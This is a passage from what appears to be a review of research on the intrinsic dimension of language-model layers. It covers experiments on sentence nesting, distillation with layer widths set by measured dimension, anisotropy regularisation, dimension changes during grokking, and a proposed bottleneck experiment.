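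Factors other than nesting also matter. Joining the clauses with "or" gives a structure as flat as joining them with "and", but it produced a higher dimension in five of the six models. Baroni and colleagues suspect that "or" makes the meaning more complex because it presents alternatives. The ambiguous sentences, where either person could have given birth, are weaker evidence. Their nouns differ from those in the clear sentences, so the variety of the input may differ too, and each estimate uses only 2,176 sentences instead of 10,000.

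The team also tested whether the models represent subordinated sentences as containing more information. For each sentence in one set, they found its nearest neighbour and checked how close the counterparts of those two sentences were in the other set. Around the peak in five models, neighbours among the subordinated sentences became better predictors of neighbours among the coordinated ones than the reverse. That makes sense if a subordinated sentence conveys roughly the same information as its coordinated partner, plus what is being babbled. The asymmetry is small because the two sets remain very similar throughout.

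In a last experiment, they removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer generally changed more predictions for subordinated sentences, and in four models the effect was especially strong within the peak. The other two contrasts showed no such difference. The peak layers evidently matter for subordinated sentences, but removing a layer removes everything it computes, so this experiment doesn't show that the layer's high dimension is responsible.

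All six models had finished training. Running the same sentences through Pythia-12B's checkpoints would be an informative next step and would take little compute. At step 0, "and" and "that" are two arbitrary vectors, so the two sets should have almost the same dimension. If the gap in dimension appeared when the model began to handle subordinate clauses correctly, that would link the peak to grammar much more closely than benchmark scores do.

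### Giving each layer the width it uses

Kim tested whether a model benefits from more capacity in layers with a higher measured dimension. Kim used distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Each student began as a copy of its teacher with some MLP entries removed, and then trained for 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens.

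For each teacher, Kim built three students with the same total MLP width. The first set each layer's width from its PCA score. The second gave every layer the same width, as most language models do. The third, the inverted student, reversed the measured pattern, so a layer that should have been 1,000 entries wider than average was about 1,000 narrower. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The spread measures how much the teacher's layers differ in the share of width they need.

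| Teacher | Inverted widths | Uniform widths | Measured widths | Teacher's own score | Spread across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.84 | 61.31 | 61.83 | 67.42 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.19 | 53.36 | 54.24 | 67.56 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.58 | 57.59 | 60.10 | 66.49 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.85 | 65.20 | 67.48 | 72.23 | 0.192 |

The measured widths did best for all four teachers, and the gain was larger for teachers whose layers differed more. They beat uniform widths by 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.5 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.5 for Llama-3-8B, where the gain was positive in each of three training runs. Students with inverted widths did worst, so uneven widths do not help in themselves. The measured widths gained almost nothing for three smaller teachers, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the layers of these teachers also differ little, so size may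 not be the reason.

Several controls strengthen the result. Before any training, the uniform student of Qwen3-8B scored higher than the one with measured widths, but the order reversed within 1,000 steps. The advantage in that model therefore arose during training, not from a better starting point. The order was also the same when Kim trained the Qwen2.5-3B students on ordinary next-token prediction without a teacher. When Kim gave Llama-3-8B the more middle-heavy widths measured on Qwen3-8B, it scored 60.53, below both the uniform student (60.85) and the one with its own measured widths (61.72). These are single runs, but they suggest that just making the middle layers wider is not enough to produce the gain.

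The method of counting directions also matters. Kim tried choosing the widths by explained variance instead of cosine similarity. In Gemma-3-4B, one direction holds more than 90 percent of the variance in each of two middle layers, so the variance rule cut one of these layers to 128 of its 10,240 entries. The resulting student scored 52.60, below the 53.36 of the student with uniform widths. A model can evidently depend on many directions in a layer even when one of them holds most of the variance.

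The experiment shows that some models make good use of extra width in their middle MLPs. This is evidence against a simple by-product account of those directions, since removing them lowers performance. We can infer much less from it about abstraction. For both Qwen teachers, the largest gain over uniform width, which reached nearly five points, was on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. MMLU depends heavily on factual knowledge, and Kim cites research that locates factual associations in middle MLPs. Storing more facts could therefore explain much of the gain, which would be consistent with both the memorisation and abstraction explanations.

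The test also concerns a linear dimension inside the MLPs. Llama-3-8B gained only half a point, even though its residual stream has a clear middle-layer peak. Because every student inherited weights from a finished model, the experiment can't show whether a network needs this pattern to learn. Testing that would require starting from random weights. Kim mentions that Ikeda and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters from scratch with wider MLPs in the middle layers. Measuring the intrinsic dimension of such models during training would be a useful addition.

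### Changing anisotropy during fine-tuning

Another way to test the role of geometry is to change it while a model trains. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, did this during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a specific task. They added a term based on IsoScore\*, the rescaled participation ratio:

total loss = task loss + λ · (1 − IsoScore\*)

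A positive λ pushes the representations towards an even spread, and a negative λ makes them more anisotropic. The score pools token vectors from all layers, so the model can change whichever layers reduce the total loss most. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks, with five random seeds each.

Performance tended to fall when Rudman and Eickhoff made the representations more even and to rise when they made them less even. With a negative λ, the average score beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and was lower in five. But the differences were small. The largest gain and the largest loss were each 1.2 points, both in DistilBERT. Rudman and Eickhoff also chose the best λ for each combination, and this extra tuning, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have, could account for some of the gains.

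Intrinsic dimension changed in the same direction as the evenness of the spread. On film-review sentences, a negative λ lowered the TwoNN estimate and a positive λ raised it. Stretching a cloud of points along one axis need not change its intrinsic dimension much, so the network must have altered more than the scale of a few directions. Because the two properties changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. If anisotropic models did better, the reason could be their anisotropy, their lower dimension or some other change that the extra term caused.

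These results may be compatible with the idea that a high dimension is useful in pretraining. A model that only has to label reviews as positive or negative can discard most of its information about a sentence, so a lower dimension may suit that task. In pretraining, the model has to predict every kind of continuation, so the same information may be worth keeping. Rudman and Eickhoff suggest using their method in pretraining, which would test this explanation.

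They compared their method with an older one that penalises the average cosine similarity. The older method moved the mean of the vectors towards the origin but left their spread as uneven as before, with IsoScore\* values below 0.01. Researchers therefore need to choose an intervention that acts on the property in question, and measure that property afterwards to confirm that it changed.

### Falling dimension when a model generalises

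*Less is More* links a lower dimension to generalisation more directly. The study applies TwoNN to the 64 or 128 nearest neighbours of each sampled token vector and averages the results. Most of the measurements come from the last layer.

In its grokking experiment, two-layer transformers were trained on addition modulo 197, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 197. For example, 155 + 88 gives 46. The training data contained between 10 and 50 percent of all possible sums, and every model soon became nearly perfect on the sums it was trained on. The local dimension of the training examples rose over the first few thousand steps. In the models that went on to solve new sums, it then dropped significantly as accuracy on those sums first improved. The models trained on only 10 or 15 percent of the sums didn't generalise within 60,000 steps, and their dimension stayed mostly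 flat after the initial rise.

A similar pattern appeared when BERT learned to classify emotions in dialogue. The local dimension fell from about 9.9 to 7.3 in the first pass through the data. It then rose slowly to about 8 while the error on held-out data grew, a sign that the model was memorising its training examples.

These results fit the view that memorising takes more dimensions than understanding. But they need not contradict a peak that keeps growing during pretraining, mainly because the tasks are so different. A model that has found the simple rule for modular addition no longer needs to distinguish the individual sums, whereas natural language has no single rule that replaces everything else. When a model learns about subordinate clauses, for example, it learns a new way in which sentences can differ, so better generalisation could well require more dimensions.

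A drop in dimension can also be limited to one kind of text. In the same study, fine-tuning the encoder RoBERTa on a set of dialogues clearly lowered the local dimension for held-out dialogues from that set but hardly changed it for Wikipedia articles or Reddit comments. Researchers measure the middle-layer peak on general text, where such a drop may not appear.

The choice of layer explains less of the disagreement between *Less is More* and Cheng and colleagues. The last layer may well compress while the middle layers expand, and Joshi and colleagues found that the last layer's MLP outputs had a lower dimension in better-performing Llama models. But Cheng and colleagues saw dimension rise at every layer of Pythia-6.9B, so late-layer compression can't reconcile the two results on its own.

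### The missing experiment

None of these experiments prevents the peak from forming during pretraining. To do that, an experiment would need to cap the intrinsic dimension of the middle layers and then test which abilities develop late.

A penalty on the TwoNN estimate is awkward because small changes in the vectors can switch which points are nearest neighbours. A penalty on linear dimension would be easier to compute, but lowering it might not lower the intrinsic dimension. A more direct method is to put a bottleneck after every layer in the range where the peak normally forms. One small network would compress each residual-stream vector to, say, ten numbers, and a second would expand them back to full width, with no skip connection around the two networks. The output vectors would then have an intrinsic dimension of at most ten, though they could still lie on a curved surface that spans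 many more linear dimensions.

The capped model would probably learn more slowly in general, so comparing it with an ordinary model at the same training step would be unfair. A fairer comparison would use checkpoints with equal prediction loss on held-out text. This loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, so if the capped model had weaker grammar at the same loss, it would have to be predicting something else better.

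Each explanation then predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Capped model compared with an ordinary one at equal loss |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | grammar and meaning arrive late, especially for nested sentences |
| Memorisation | recall of training phrases and earlier words arrives late, while grammar is on time |
| Input | performance is worse on text with many independent choices and normal on text with few |
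| By-product | no ability arrives late |

The experiment would need two control models. The first would have the same kind of bottlenecks, but with thousands of numbers instead of ten, to show whether the added networks themselves cause a delay. The second would have the ten-number bottlenecks at layers outside the peak. If the second model learned grammar equally late, the cap would cause the delay wherever it was placed, and the peak would have no special role.

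The experiment closest to this design changes the curvature of a text's path from token to token. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, trained small 12-layer GPT-2 models from random weights on 100 million tokens. In some models they penalised curvature at layers 7 and 8, which made the paths straighter, and in others they rewarded it. They trained each version and an ordinary baseline with three random seeds.

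The straighter models made slightly more confident predictions, and their loss on held-out text was no worse. This shows that researchers can reshape the middle layers during pretraining without increasing the loss, which the missing experiment also requires. However, the same penalty at other layers consistently increased the loss. A control with bottlenecks outside the peak might therefore need much more training to reach the same loss, which would complicate the comparison.

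Curvature describes the path within one text, whereas intrinsic dimension describes how thousands of texts differ. In Pythia-2.8B, curvature fell substantially in the early and middle layers at about step 1,000 (0.7 percent of training), around the time Lee and colleagues found the dip in dimension. But King and colleagues looked at the effect of curvature on confidence, not on grammar or meaning. They also restricted that comparison to sentences whose curvature had changed in the intended direction in both kinds of model, so the average effect over all sentences may be smaller.

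Chen and colleagues measured grammar in their BERT experiment, but they intervened on attention instead of geometry. Combining the two approaches would take fairly little compute with models as small as those of King and colleagues. Researchers would first have to check that an ordinary model of that size forms a middle-layer peak after so little text. If it doesn't, they would need a larger model or a longer training run to learn anything from a cap.
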